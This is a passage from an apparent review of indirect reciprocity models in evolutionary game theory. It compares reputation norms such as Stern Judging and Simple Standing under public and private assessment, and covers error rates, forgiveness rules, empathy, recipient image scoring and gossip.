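A higher ε makes refusing more tempting because more refusals go unnoticed. The chance e matters because other people's help may fail to arrive, which makes a good reputation less valuable. A donor's own failed attempts do not affect the threshold, because the donor in this model keeps c when they fail. With ε = 0.1, e = 0.02 and μ = 0.02, the threshold is about 1.18. If observers mistook half of all refusals for help, it would be 2.13. If b were five times c, with e and μ unchanged, cooperation would remain stable even if observers missed three quarters of all refusals.

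When only assessment errors occur, the condition is 1 − 2μ > c/b. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) had already derived this version in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*. They call 1 − 2μ the social resolution, the population's ability to tell good people from bad. It is 1 when reputations are always right and 0 when they are random. It plays the same role as q, the probability of knowing someone's reputation, in Nowak's rule.

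They also found that unconditional defection is stable under every norm they examined, so cooperation is still hard to start even with a better assessment rule. If nobody helps anybody, a good reputation brings no benefit, so the theorem's Δv is 0.

Simple Standing has exactly the same threshold as Stern Judging, even though Stern Judging usually does better in simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that Stern Judging does better because deviators lose more under it. In the example with μ = 0.02, one recipient in fifty is bad. Under Simple Standing, an unconditional cooperator wastes c on that recipient and loses 0.02 per turn as donor. Under Stern Judging she also damages her reputation, and the loss is 0.116, almost six times as much. Both losses are enough for stability in a very large population, where any disadvantage counts. In a small population, chance can outweigh a slight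 disadvantage, so unconditional cooperators, on whom defectors thrive, should drift in more easily under Simple Standing.

Staying is the norm most tolerant of errors. Under it, a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps whatever reputation they had, so reputations last longer and are worth more. The advantage is small when errors are rare. With μ = 0.02 and no other errors, Δv is only about 2 per cent higher than under Stern Judging.

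The theorem also explains a partial fix for image scoring that Schmid and colleagues proposed in 2021. Under their norm, Generous Scoring, helping always earns a good reputation and refusing sometimes does too. With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, the norm would need to forgive 79 per cent of refusals. At that rate, the reputation a donor gains by helping is worth exactly c, so every action rule earns the same payoff. Discriminators no longer lose by refusing to help recipients with bad reputations, but they don't gain either, so the norm is not evolutionarily stable and other strategies can drift in.

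### Norms that forgive faster

The leading eight are not the only norms that can support full cooperation. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, describe sixteen others that require b to be more than 2c. Under these norms, a person with a bad reputation refuses even good recipients and becomes good again by doing so. Under the simplest, called Forgiver, a donor becomes bad only by refusing a good recipient while being good, and becomes good again at their next turn as donor, whatever they do.

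The higher threshold follows from the value of a good reputation. A person with a bad reputation misses one benefit b on average before their next turn as donor, but then saves c by refusing. A good reputation is therefore worth b − c, which must exceed the c a donor gives up to keep it.

Murase and Hilbe also let observers change their opinion of recipients. For example, observers might decide that a bad person whom someone has refused to help has been punished enough and is now good. Under the usual leading eight, each mistaken bad reputation leads to one refusal on average. Restoring a person's good reputation after a refusal halves that average, but raises the threshold for cooperation from b > c to b > 2c. Murase and Hilbe found this trade-off throughout the norms they studied. A community that forgives mistakes quickly also forgives real defectors quickly, so cooperation has to be more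 valuable to survive.

### How simple can a successful norm be?

Rules that take more into account might work better. Pacheco and colleagues let the 256 third-order rules, which include the two simplest members of the leading eight, compete in a simulation. There were 64 tribes of 64 people, and each tribe had a single third-order norm. People copied the action rules of successful neighbours within their tribe. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict. The one with the higher average payoff tended to win, and the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. After 9,000 generations, they recorded the norms over another 1,000, and they repeated the procedure 500 times for each value of b.

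Stern Judging emerged from these runs, even though the tribes could also have used the donor's earlier reputation. It also emerged when the simulation settled conflicts in other ways. Pacheco and colleagues attribute its success to a lack of ambiguity. Every encounter offers one good move and one bad move, so a donor can always restore or lose its reputation in a single move.

The result depends on competition between groups, which most models of indirect reciprocity do not include. Tribes also adopted a winner's norm one judgement at a time, a procedure the three authors call artificial.

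Santos and colleagues instead fixed the norm and let strategies evolve in a population of 50, with b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 1 per cent, for each of the 65,536 fourth-order norms. They measured a norm's complexity by the number of terms in the shortest logical formula that describes when a donor is good. The formula for image scoring is "helped", which has one term. Simple Standing has two terms ("helped, or the recipient is bad"), Stern Judging has four ("helped and the recipient is good, or refused and the recipient is bad"), and the most complex norm has 32.

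Under Stern Judging, more than 90 per cent of encounters led to help, and no norm with a longer formula did noticeably better. Only about 0.2 per cent of fourth-order norms reached that level. Simple Standing, one of the leading eight norms, supported high cooperation when strategies were limited to third order, but not once fourth-order strategies were available.

Santos and colleagues found that the successful fourth-order norms shared a pattern. Donors became good by helping people who had been good for two assessments in a row, and bad by refusing them. Good donors stayed good if they refused people who had been bad twice in a row, and became bad if they helped them. Only four of the leading eight norms fit this pattern, because the other four let a good donor help a bad recipient and stay good. This supports the idea that cooperation is safer when norms penalize indiscriminate generosity.

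The two simulation studies agree despite their different designs, which is good evidence that a norm needn't be elaborate when reputations are public. But both allow only two reputations. With three, the number of third-order assessment rules rises from 256 to about 387 million. *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (2021) warns that conclusions from the two-reputation models may result from oversimplification.

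### Records of a person's own actions

A short formula can still require a lot of information, since judging C means knowing A's reputation, which depends on B's. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, object that this chain has no end. Without central records or some visible mark on people in bad standing, they argue, many groups probably couldn't get this information. Santos and colleagues' measure of complexity misses this difficulty because it treats the recipient's reputation as a single term that the observer already knows.

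Clark and colleagues accept that image scoring gives people no good reason to discriminate. They ask whether records of a person's own actions could sustain cooperation in a different game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players act at once. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 + g and the cooperator loses l.

When a record contains only a player's own actions, defecting damages it equally whoever the partner is. Players will therefore cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones only if they give up less by cooperating with a partner who cooperates (g) than with one who defects (l). Mobbing a predator is an example, since it is dangerous for an animal alone and much safer when others join in.

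The proposed strategy counts each player's defections. A player's record is good until the count reaches K, then permanently bad. Two players with good records cooperate, and in any other pairing both defect. K can't be too small, because cooperation is sometimes recorded as defection by mistake, and almost everyone would soon have a bad record. It can't be too large either, because players with clean records could then defect many times without consequence.

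Defecting against a bad partner also adds to the count, so a player one step from the limit may be tempted to cooperate with a bad partner to protect their own record. This limits how valuable a good record can be, and with it the share of people who can have one. Clark and colleagues proved that, when lives are long and errors are rare, the strategy can sustain cooperation if g < l/(1 + l), and that the share of cooperators can then reach a maximum of l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, that maximum is 71 per cent.

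The donation game falls just outside the range in which such records can work. When two people can each help the other, g and l both equal c/(b − c), which is 0.25 for b = 5 and c = 1. Helping costs the same whatever the partner does, so a record of a player's own actions gives no reason to treat good and bad partners differently. Clark and colleagues call this a knife-edge case and think that theorists' reliance on it has hidden an important distinction. Their criticism seems right in that image scoring's failure in the donation game doesn't show that simple records fail everywhere, but simple records also fail where g exceeds l. Even where they succeed, a sizeable minority may have to be permanently excluded, whereas under Stern Judging nearly everyone can be in good standing.

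Records can also include the partner's action without the partner's whole history. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020) proves that such records can sustain a wider range of behavior than records of a player's own actions. An observer could then excuse a defection against someone who also defected. This doesn't help in the one-sided donation game, where the recipient takes no action, so the observer still needs to know the recipient's reputation.

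Clark and colleagues also assumed that everyone reads a record the same way, but they expected disagreement to change little as long as partners learned each other's assessments before acting. Standing norms depend more on agreement, because observers' opinions of a recipient affect how they judge the donor. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, write that it is still unclear whether cooperation is stable when people cannot share their assessments.

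## Private opinions and the cost of disagreement

Without shared assessments, a person's reputation depends on who is judging. Alice may consider Bob good while Charlie considers him bad. Theorists record these opinions in an image matrix, a table with one row and one column for each member of the population. Alice's row contains her opinions of everyone else, and her column contains everyone else's opinions of her. Under public assessment, all entries in a column are the same, so a population of 50 has 50 reputations, compared with 2,450 separate opinions under private assessment.

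People may disagree because of errors or because they saw different encounters. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* adds that these disagreements can multiply, since people who disagree about someone also judge that person's later encounters differently.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose everyone thinks well of everyone else. Bob helps somebody, but Alice mistakes this for a refusal, so one entry in the matrix is now wrong. Later Alice refuses to help Bob, which she considers justified. Charlie still thinks Bob is good, so when he sees Alice refuse, he judges her bad, and so do all the other onlookers. One wrong entry has turned nearly all of Alice's column bad, although she and Charlie follow the same norm and agree about what she did.

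This sequence is uncommon in a large population, because Bob will usually act as donor again, and give Alice a reason to change her mind, before she happens to be his donor. In a population of 50, she gets to refuse him before he acts again only about one time in 50.

Alice's mistake can also affect her opinion of people who deal with Bob, depending on the norm. Say Charlie helps Bob. Under Simple Standing, help always earns a good reputation, so Alice approves of Charlie like everyone else, and her mistake goes no further. Under Stern Judging, it is bad to help a bad person, so Alice thinks badly of Charlie too. Each disagreement therefore creates about one more before it disappears, as each bad reputation does under Shunning.

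A short calculation shows where this leads. Under Stern Judging, two people who watch the same donor reach different verdicts if they disagree about the recipient, unless an error by one of them happens to cancel the disagreement. Let d be the chance that two people disagree about a third, and let e be the chance that exactly one of them makes an error. In the time it takes everyone to act as donor once on average, d changes at the rate

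e(1 − 2d),

which is positive until d reaches one half. With a 2 per cent error rate, e is about 0.039. If everyone agrees at the start, two people disagree about a third 27 per cent of the time after ten turns each as donor, and 49 per cent of the time after fifty. A lower error rate slows the process but doesn't change where it ends.

Satoshi Uchida found in 2010 that Stern Judging did badly when information was private. In 2013, Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki showed that under this norm everyone ends up being considered good by half the population and bad by the other half. Stern Judging had looked like the best norm under public assessment, so these results raised the question of how the rest of the leading eight would do.

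### Which of the leading eight survive

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight norms in simulations. Each of 50 players kept a private list of who was good and who was bad. A bystander had a 90 per cent chance of seeing any given act, and each player who learned of the act had an independent 5 per cent chance of misreading it. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. In each set of runs, players following one of the eight norms competed with unconditional cooperators and defectors. Players tended to copy others who earned more and very occasionally switched to a random strategy.

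In a separate simulation, the strategies stayed fixed in a population with 30 players of each kind, to show what the followers of each norm came to think of the others. The table combines the two sets of results:

| Norm | Followers judge each other good | Followers judge unconditional cooperators good | Followers judge defectors good | Norm's share of the population when strategies evolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
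| Standing | 88% | 97% | 8% | 30% |
| Consistent Standing | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89% |
| Simple Standing | 90% | 96% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Unnamed (L4) | 87% | 95% | 31% | 0.1% |
| Unnamed (L5) | 65% | 70% | 42% | 0.5% |
| Stern Judging | 50% | 51% | 50% | 0% |
| Staying | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24% |
| Judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Simple Standing, Stern Judging and the two unnamed norms almost vanish. All four give a good reputation to a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient, so a defector can gain a good reputation by meeting another defector. This does little harm while defectors are rare, but it makes them very hard to remove once they are common. In a population of defectors, a single follower of any of these norms had less than one chance in a thousand of taking over.

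Judging reaches 50 per cent only because its followers think everyone is bad and never help, which makes them equivalent to defectors. With Standing and Staying, the population cycles. Unconditional cooperators displace the norm's followers, defectors displace the unconditional cooperators, and the norm eventually returns, but defectors dominate the population most of the time.

Only Consistent Standing usually beats both rivals, but its followers refuse each other so often that the population rarely cooperates in more than 65 per cent of encounters. This low rate may help the norm survive, because unconditional cooperators give up c every time and are judged good only slightly more often than the norm's own followers. Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, a thesis that includes this study, also reports that Consistent Standing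 can be invaded by a rival norm that differs in one verdict: it judges a good donor bad for refusing a bad recipient. Consistent Standing's 89 per cent share therefore depends partly on having only two competitors.

The thesis also traces the effects of a single disagreement in a population where everyone follows the same norm and nobody makes another mistake. Everyone is certain to regain a good reputation under Standing, Consistent Standing, Simple Standing and L5. Under the other four norms, the population can split permanently into two camps, each thinking well of its own members and badly of the other camp's.

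Under Stern Judging, such a split sustains itself. When Alice helps a member of her own camp, her camp approves, but the other camp disapproves because it sees her helping someone bad. When she refuses to help a member of the other camp, her camp again approves and the other camp again disapproves. She therefore cannot improve her reputation with the other camp while following her norm. Under Simple Standing, the other camp would think better of her when it saw her help.

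### Why independent opinions rule out stable discrimination

These simulations leave open whether a better norm might succeed where the leading eight fail. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, proved that no norm can make discrimination evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent. Their analysis describes the whole image matrix by two numbers:

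- h is the chance that one randomly chosen person thinks another is good.
- h_G is the chance that a second person thinks somebody is good, given that the first person does.

Under public assessment, h_G is 1. If opinions are independent, h_G equals h, so learning that Charlie thinks Bob is good gives no information about what Alice thinks. Opinions are independent in a large population with a single norm if each act has only one randomly chosen witness, because Alice and Charlie then base their opinions of Bob on different acts.

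Suppose Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie, who may later be her donor, watches. Charlie's judgment of Alice will depend on what he thinks of Bob, but her own opinion of Bob doesn't help her guess Charlie's. If she helps only people she thinks are good, her choices will look random to Charlie. She might as well ignore her own opinion and help everyone if a good reputation is worth more to her than what she gives up by helping, or nobody if it is worth less.

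The algebra takes only a few lines. Let everyone else be a discriminator, and let Alice help in a share p of her encounters. Let s_G be the amount by which helping instead of refusing raises her chance of a good verdict from an observer who thinks the recipient is good, and let s_B be the corresponding amount for an observer who thinks the recipient is bad. Each kind of observer turns up with probability h or 1 − h, whatever Alice thinks of the recipient. Helping therefore raises her chance of a good reputation by

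s = h·s_G + (1 − h)·s_B,

and her payoff is p(bs − c) plus a constant. This is a straight line in p, so the highest payoff is always at one end, with p = 1 if bs > c and p = 0 if bs < c. A discriminator's p lies somewhere in between.

Stern Judging provides the starkest example. Under this norm, a donor looks good to an observer who shares her opinion of the recipient, unless the observer makes an error. If opinions are independent, two people share an opinion with probability h² + (1 − h)². With an error rate of 2 per cent, h must therefore satisfy

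h = 0.98[h² + (1 − h)²] + 0.02 × 2h(1 − h),

and the only solution between 0 and 1 is h = 0.5. A reputation then says no more about a person than a coin toss. Half of all observers approve when Alice helps and the other half approve when she refuses, so s = 0 and helping earns her nothing.

The same method gives the payoffs under the other rules, again with b = 5, c = 1 and 2 per cent error. Each person acts once as donor and once as recipient per round:

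| Resident norm | h | Return on one act of help (bs) | Discriminator earns | Lone unconditional cooperator earns | Lone defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Simple Standing | 87.5% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Stern Judging | 50% | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Shunning | 2% | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

Simple Standing comes closest to working. It keeps most reputations good and makes defection unprofitable, but unconditional cooperators earn more than agents who follow it. Leimar and Hammerstein found the same problem in image scoring. Excusing justified defection solved it under public assessment, where everyone knew which refusals were justified. When opinions are private, Charlie considers Alice's refusal to help Bob justified only if he also thinks badly of Bob.

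The one exception is a tie, when bs equals c. Generous Scoring produces this tie, but other strategies can enter the population by drift, as they can under public assessment.

Murase and Hilbe extended the argument to more elaborate norms, including norms with any number of reputation levels, higher-order norms, and norms that also update the recipient's reputation. They also showed that every norm is vulnerable to people who help at random at the same overall rate as the residents. In the Simple Standing example, such people help in 87.5 per cent of encounters. Residents can't tell these random helpers from other residents, even after the random helpers have become common.

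The proof covers populations with at most two strategies, and the paper states that a mixture of several might still sustain cooperation. In earlier models by Isamu Okada and colleagues, followers of Simple Standing coexisted with unconditional cooperators, and together they kept defectors out. This is possible because once people behave differently, their opinions of one another are no longer independent. If Alice thinks badly of Bob, he is a little more likely to belong to the type that others also think badly of.

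The effect can be very small. With the payoffs above, such a mixture balances at about 21 per cent discriminators and 79 per cent unconditional cooperators. Both earn 3.98 per round, and a lone defector earns only 0.004 less. Chance would easily outweigh that difference in a population of ordinary size. Whether such mixtures can resist a wider range of strategies is an open question.

### When everyone sees the same acts

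Opinions are correlated if several people witness the same act. Alice's opinion of Bob then tells her something about Charlie's. Let h_B be the chance that Charlie thinks Bob is good when Alice thinks he is bad. Discrimination is Alice's best choice if helping is worthwhile when she thinks Bob is good and not worthwhile when she thinks he is bad:

b[h_G·s_G + (1 − h_G)·s_B] > c > b[h_B·s_G + (1 − h_B)·s_B].

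With independent opinions, h_G and h_B both equal h, so the two outer expressions are identical and the condition can't hold. Under public assessment, h_G is 1 and h_B is 0, which gives the conditions from the previous section.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, had already solved the case in which everyone sees every act but makes their own errors in judging it. They tested all 16 second-order assessment rules against one another and found that only three could be evolutionarily stable: Simple Standing, Shunning, and a rule of judging everyone bad. Of these, only Simple Standing supports much cooperation. When the error rate μ is small, its followers help in about 1 − 2μ of encounters, compared with about μ under Shunning. Stern Judging is never stable, because h and h_G are both one half even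 when everyone watches the same acts.

Simple Standing works only if the benefit b is neither too small nor too large compared with the cost c. Murase and Hilbe used this solution to show that, when errors are rare, discriminators are stable for b between c and 2c. They note that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found the same limits in their later study of the leading eight.

The lower limit holds because help must be worth more than it costs. The upper limit depends on how Alice should treat people she thinks are bad. She alone has misjudged about half of them. The others do have bad reputations, mostly because they refused someone whom only they had misjudged. Alice can't tell which kind Bob is, so h_B is about one half. If she refuses him, she saves c, but there is an even chance that Charlie thinks Bob is good and therefore judges her to be bad, which will lose her b. She therefore gains by refusing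 only if b/2 is less than c. If b is larger, she does better to help everyone than to risk her good reputation on her own judgement.

When b is five times c, as in the running example, unconditional cooperators can therefore invade. In a simulation by Murase and Hilbe, they spread only until they reached a stable mixture with the discriminators, so cooperation did not collapse at once. People who helped at random earned less than the discriminators, but they did not when each act had a single witness.

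With larger errors, the range depends on which rivals are allowed. With 10 per cent error, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found Simple Standing stable for b between 1.92 and 4.38 times c. Their rivals differ in how they judge others, but all refuse people they think are bad. Even someone whose rule calls everyone good therefore misjudges a tenth of people and refuses them. This makes them weaker competitors than true unconditional cooperators, who can invade once b exceeds about 2.2c, by the condition above. Below 1.92c, people who judge by image scoring can invade. Simple Standing therefore resists both sets of rivals only in a very narrow range, when b is between about 1.9 and 2.2 times c.

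These limits also help explain why Simple Standing did so badly in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the disagreement to method, since they asked whether a common norm resists rare rivals in a very large population, while the simulations measured how often each strategy prevailed in a small population subject to chance. But Hilbe and colleagues also set b at 5c, where unconditional cooperators should be able to invade. Both studies can be right, since Simple Standing can resist invasion under favourable conditions but recovers poorly once defectors have taken over.

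A norm between Simple Standing and Stern Judging does better than either. If observers approve about half the time when someone helps a bad recipient, people still judge each other good about 90 per cent of the time, and cooperation is stable over a wider range of benefits. This range shrinks as fewer people witness each act and disappears when each act has only one witness.

Stern Judging itself could work if people agreed more. It has no upper limit on the benefit, because it penalizes those who help everyone. It requires only that

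b/c > 1/((2h_G − 1)(1 − 2μ)).

With b = 5, c = 1 and 2 per cent error, h_G must exceed about 0.60, but the norm produces 0.50 when everyone judges alone. To raise h_G enough, people would have to talk to one another or change how they form their opinions.

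## How observers can come to agree without talking

Several models keep opinions private but change what people observe or how they judge it. Some make disagreement rarer, while others leave people disagreeing but limit the harm to donors' reputations. All of these models are constrained by Murase and Hilbe's proof that no norm can make discrimination stable if opinions are independent.

### Judging people by more than one action

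In most models, observers replace their opinion of a donor after every action they see, so one misread action can turn a good reputation bad. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024), each observer sees M actions by the same donor, drawn at random from the donor's encounters, before forming an opinion. The observer judges each action separately, using the population's norm, and considers the donor good if at least a share q of the M actions were good. Different observers draw different actions and do not communicate.

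With two observations, a strict observer requires both actions to be good, while a tolerant one is satisfied with one. Michel-Mata and colleagues call the tolerant rule "look twice, forgive once". If a single action looks good with probability p, the strict observer approves of the donor with probability p² and the tolerant one with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The table shows how often discriminators end up judging each other good if they all start with good reputations, observers misjudge 2 per cent of actions, and 2 per cent of intended help fails:

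| Assessment rule | One action | Two actions, both must be good | Two actions, one must be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 34% | under 1% | 99.8% |
| Simple Standing | 83% | 54% | 99.8% |
| Stern Judging | 50% | 32% | 99.8% |
| Shunning | 2% | under 1% | 99.8% |

Seeing a second action makes things worse for strict observers, because it is another chance to see something bad, but it helps tolerant observers. Under Stern Judging, if half of all reputations are good, a single action looks good half the time, but an observer who looks at two actions and forgives one bad one approves of three donors out of four. People then agree more often about recipients, so later actions look better too, which raises agreement further. Eventually, two people disagree about a third person only 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when they judge by one action.

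Looking twice also lets discriminators beat unconditional cooperators. With one observation, a donor's payoff changes linearly with how often she helps, so it is best to help either always or never. With two observations and some tolerance, the relationship is no longer linear, because a donor who already helps most of the time gains little reputation by helping more. Under image scoring with b = 5 and c = 1, the best frequency is about 93 per cent. Discriminators, who occasionally refuse someone, therefore earn more than unconditional cooperators, but only by about 0.001 per round. That is enough in the infinitely large population that Michel-Mata and colleagues analysed, but chance would easily outweigh it in a small one.

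Someone who ignored reputations and helped at random 93 per cent of the time would do better still, earning about 0.02 more than the discriminators. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that such random helpers can invade, as the proof about independent opinions suggests. But the proof does not cover mixtures of several strategies, and in their model a population of mostly tolerant observers and a few strict ones resisted defectors and every kind of random helper the researchers tested.

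The rule itself could also evolve. When the number of observations was fixed, people became more forgiving if errors were common or helping took little sacrifice, and stricter if judgements were accurate or helping took a large sacrifice. When tolerance was fixed and the number of observations could change, the population usually settled on the smallest available number above one, even though extra observations carried no penalty. People who see more actions judge more accurately, which helps them cooperate with one another. But they are also more likely to think well of people who see fewer, who can then occasionally refuse to help without losing their good reputation. Only very high error rates or very large benefits favoured more observations. When tolerance and the number of observations evolved together, "look twice, forgive once" usually survived alongside stricter rules based on four,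 six or eight actions.

The result also held when some people judged by image scoring and others by Stern Judging, since donors' treatment of good recipients is judged the same way under both rules. The result does not explain how cooperation starts, because a lone discriminator among defectors gets no help however carefully she judges. Under Stern Judging, looking twice would even lead her to consider more of the defectors good, 62 per cent compared with 50 per cent if she looked once, because they appear to be refusing to help bad people.

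### Graded scores and random forgiveness

Observers can also keep a running score. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) combines the leading eight norms with scores from −5 to +5. An observer adds a point for a good action, subtracts one for a bad action, and treats anyone with a score of at least 0 as good. If Alice misreads one of Bob's actions, her score for him may be 4 while Charlie's is 5, but both still think he is good. Charlie would have to judge Bob's actions bad six more times than good before his score for Bob fell to −1 and he considered Bob bad.

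This makes people agree more, and it changed which norms succeeded against unconditional cooperators and defectors. With 5 per cent error and b = 5c, Standing and Staying each made up more than 80 per cent of the population, up from 30 and 24 per cent with only two reputations. Consistent Standing also stayed above 80 per cent, and Judging reached almost 70. The other four norms still did badly, because defectors can earn approval under them by refusing to help one another.

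Schmid and colleagues found the most cooperation when the reputation scale had an intermediate number of levels. A longer scale protects good people from mistakes, but it also lets people with high scores refuse to help several times before anyone treats them as bad. The study assumed that everyone uses the same scale and threshold, which is itself a form of agreement.

Forgiving people at random works much less well. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, followers of Standing pardoned 5 per cent of the people they would otherwise have judged bad. With 5 per cent error, this raised their chance of judging a defector good from 7.5 to 13.9 per cent. It also made them think slightly worse of each other. Defectors' long-run share of the population rose from 66 to 79 per cent.

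Each observer decides privately whether to pardon a defector. If Alice pardons a defector and Charlie doesn't, she will think badly of Charlie when he refuses to help that defector. Generous assessment therefore adds to the disagreement it is supposed to reduce. "Look twice, forgive once" is different because people have to earn forgiveness by doing something good.

A donor can instead be generous by helping someone she thinks is bad. Onlookers can see this, so it doesn't create hidden differences of opinion. But the help often goes to defectors, and under most norms it puts the donor's reputation at risk. It increased cooperation only under the Staying norm, whose share rose only from 24 to 27 per cent.

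### Taking the donor's point of view

Charlie can judge Alice fairly even if they disagree about Bob. If Alice (the donor) refuses to help Bob (the recipient), Charlie can base his judgment on whether she thinks Bob is bad, rather than on his own opinion of Bob. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) calls this empathy and defines E as the probability that an observer uses the donor's opinion of the recipient. When E is 0, everyone judges from their own point of view, and when E is 1, the model is mathematically equivalent to one in which everyone shares the same opinions.

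Empathy mainly reduces the effects of disagreement. Alice and Charlie may still disagree about Bob, but this no longer damages Alice's reputation. Empathy also prevents new disagreements, since two onlookers with different opinions of Bob can still agree about Alice.

In simulations with 100 people, the norm that produced the most cooperation depended on the level of empathy. When empathy was high, Stern Judging did best, followed by Simple Standing and image scoring. When empathy was close to 0, image scoring did best, because its judgments don't depend on the recipient. Empathy could also spread by imitation, but not from every starting level. Under Shunning, it had to start above a threshold, which was lower when the benefit of cooperation was larger. Below the threshold, empathy disappeared and defectors then took over.

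The model makes the strong assumption that observers know what the donor really thinks. A donor who wanted to save c could claim to have a low opinion of everyone he refused. Observers who believed such claims would excuse the selfish donors they need to identify.

### Norms that spread between groups

Most of these results come from contests among a few strategies. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, let all 2,080 distinct third-order norms compete, which took about 550 million simulations. Everyone saw every action but made their own errors. In a single population of 50, fewer than 20 per cent of encounters led to help. Norms such as Standing could replace defectors, but unconditional cooperators then drifted in, sometimes after other norms had spread first, and defectors followed them. The study of graded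 scores tested norms against only two rivals, so success there is weak evidence that a norm would survive among many.

The outcome changed when Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups. People met only members of their own group and mostly imitated them, but they occasionally copied someone from another group. Cooperative groups earned more, so outsiders copied them more often. Nearly everyone cooperated across a wide range of benefits and error rates. A few groups of defectors always remained, which kept unconditional cooperators from taking over everywhere else. This high level of cooperation required many groups and third-order norms. With only second-order norms, cooperation mostly stayed below 50 per cent.

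Standing was usually the most successful norm. Like Simple Standing, it lets a good donor help a bad recipient and stay good, which keeps disagreements about recipients from spreading. Dividing people into groups helps this norm survive and so limits the damage when they disagree, but it doesn't give them a new way to reach agreement.

### Judging the recipient as well

Under the remedies above, an encounter changes only the donor's reputation. But when Alice refuses to help Bob, she also reveals what she thinks of him. In August 2026, Kobe University announced a model by the social psychologist Tham Yukari Jessica and her colleagues in which onlookers use this information to privately update their opinions of both people. A rule for judging recipients that the researchers call recipient image scoring worked particularly well. Under this rule, onlookers judge a recipient to be good if he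 gets help and bad if he is refused.

Suppose Alice wrongly thinks Bob is bad while everyone else thinks he is good. If she sees Charlie help Bob, she changes her mind. If she instead meets Bob first and refuses to help him, everyone else comes to think he is bad too. In both cases, the onlookers adopt the donor's view of Bob without being told it.

The effect on disagreement can be large. Under Stern Judging alone, the chance d of disagreement changes at the rate e(1 − 2d), where e is again the chance that exactly one of two observers errs. Now let everyone see every encounter and apply recipient image scoring too. Whenever someone is a recipient, two onlookers replace their old opinions of that person with new ones that differ only if exactly one of them errs. This adds e − d to the rate, so disagreement settles at

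d = 2e/(1 + 2e).

If each judgement has a 2 per cent chance of error, the figure is about 7 per cent instead of 50. The remaining opinions are also correlated, so the proof about independent opinions no longer applies.

Tham and colleagues used the supercomputer Fugaku to test more than a million norms, each combining rules for acting, judging donors and judging recipients. They found 61 that were evolutionarily stable and led to high cooperation, and all 61 included some updating of recipients' reputations.

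If both assessment rules can use the action and the two people's earlier reputations, there are 16 × 256 × 256 = 1,048,576 possible norms, and only 4,096 of them leave recipients' reputations alone. It is therefore not very surprising that all 61 successful norms can change recipients' reputations. The failure of all 4,096 is more informative, because they include the leading eight. That failure probably depends on the payoffs and error rates in the test, since Simple Standing can be stable with private opinions when b is between c and 2c. The search also covered only norms that were already common, so it doesn't show that any of the 61 could spread among defectors.

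Recipient image scoring produces agreement, but people can agree on something false. Suppose everyone thinks well of Bob, and Alice tries to help him but fails. If onlookers judge only donors, Alice gets a bad reputation and Bob keeps his good one. Under recipient image scoring, Bob gets a bad reputation too, although he has done nothing. The next donor then feels justified in refusing him, and the refusal confirms his bad reputation.

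If onlookers judge donors by Stern Judging, Bob can restore his reputation by helping a good person the next time he is a donor. On average, someone who is equally likely to be donor or recipient is refused help once more before that chance comes, while someone who can help in only one encounter out of ten is refused nine more times. The rule is therefore hardest on people who often need help and can rarely give it. If onlookers judged only donors, Alice's failure could not have damaged Bob's reputation.

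The opposite rule, under which a person who is refused is then judged good, would protect him. Murase and Hilbe cite experimental evidence that people sympathize with a defector's victims. But the rule would also forgive real defectors, as in their model with shared opinions.

Tham warns that judging people by how others treat them could contribute to exclusion or bullying if people treat someone badly simply because they see others doing it. She adds that whether people form reputations this way is still an empirical question.

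## How much gossip cooperation needs

Alice and Charlie could settle a disagreement about Bob by talking about him. Theorists who assume that everyone shares the same opinions usually justify the assumption by saying that gossip travels fast. This leaves open how much gossip is needed to bring people into agreement, and whether gossip still works when people hear only from those they know.

### Reports and verdicts

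Gossip can be a report of what someone did or a verdict about them. Alice may tell Charlie that Bob refused to help Dan, or she may tell him only that Bob is bad. If Charlie hears the report, he still has to judge Bob's refusal, and his judgement may depend on what he thinks of Dan. If he accepts the verdict, he adopts Alice's opinion, including any mistake she has made.

Reports alone would not make Stern Judging work. If everyone heard an accurate report of every act, they would know only what people who see every act know, and such people still disagree about a third person half the time under this norm. Reports help more under Simple Standing, which can be stable when everyone knows about the same acts and b is between c and 2c. Accepting a verdict makes the listener agree with the speaker under any norm.

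### Copying a random person's opinion

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, worked out how much gossip is enough when people pass on verdicts. Their model has three steps:

1. Everyone plays the donation game with everyone else. Each person then forms a private opinion of every donor from one randomly chosen act. Observers usually pick different acts, so their opinions are independent.
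2. People gossip for T rounds. In each round, and for each person they discuss, everyone picks a random member of the population and adopts that member's opinion. Observation and gossip then alternate until the share of good reputations settles.
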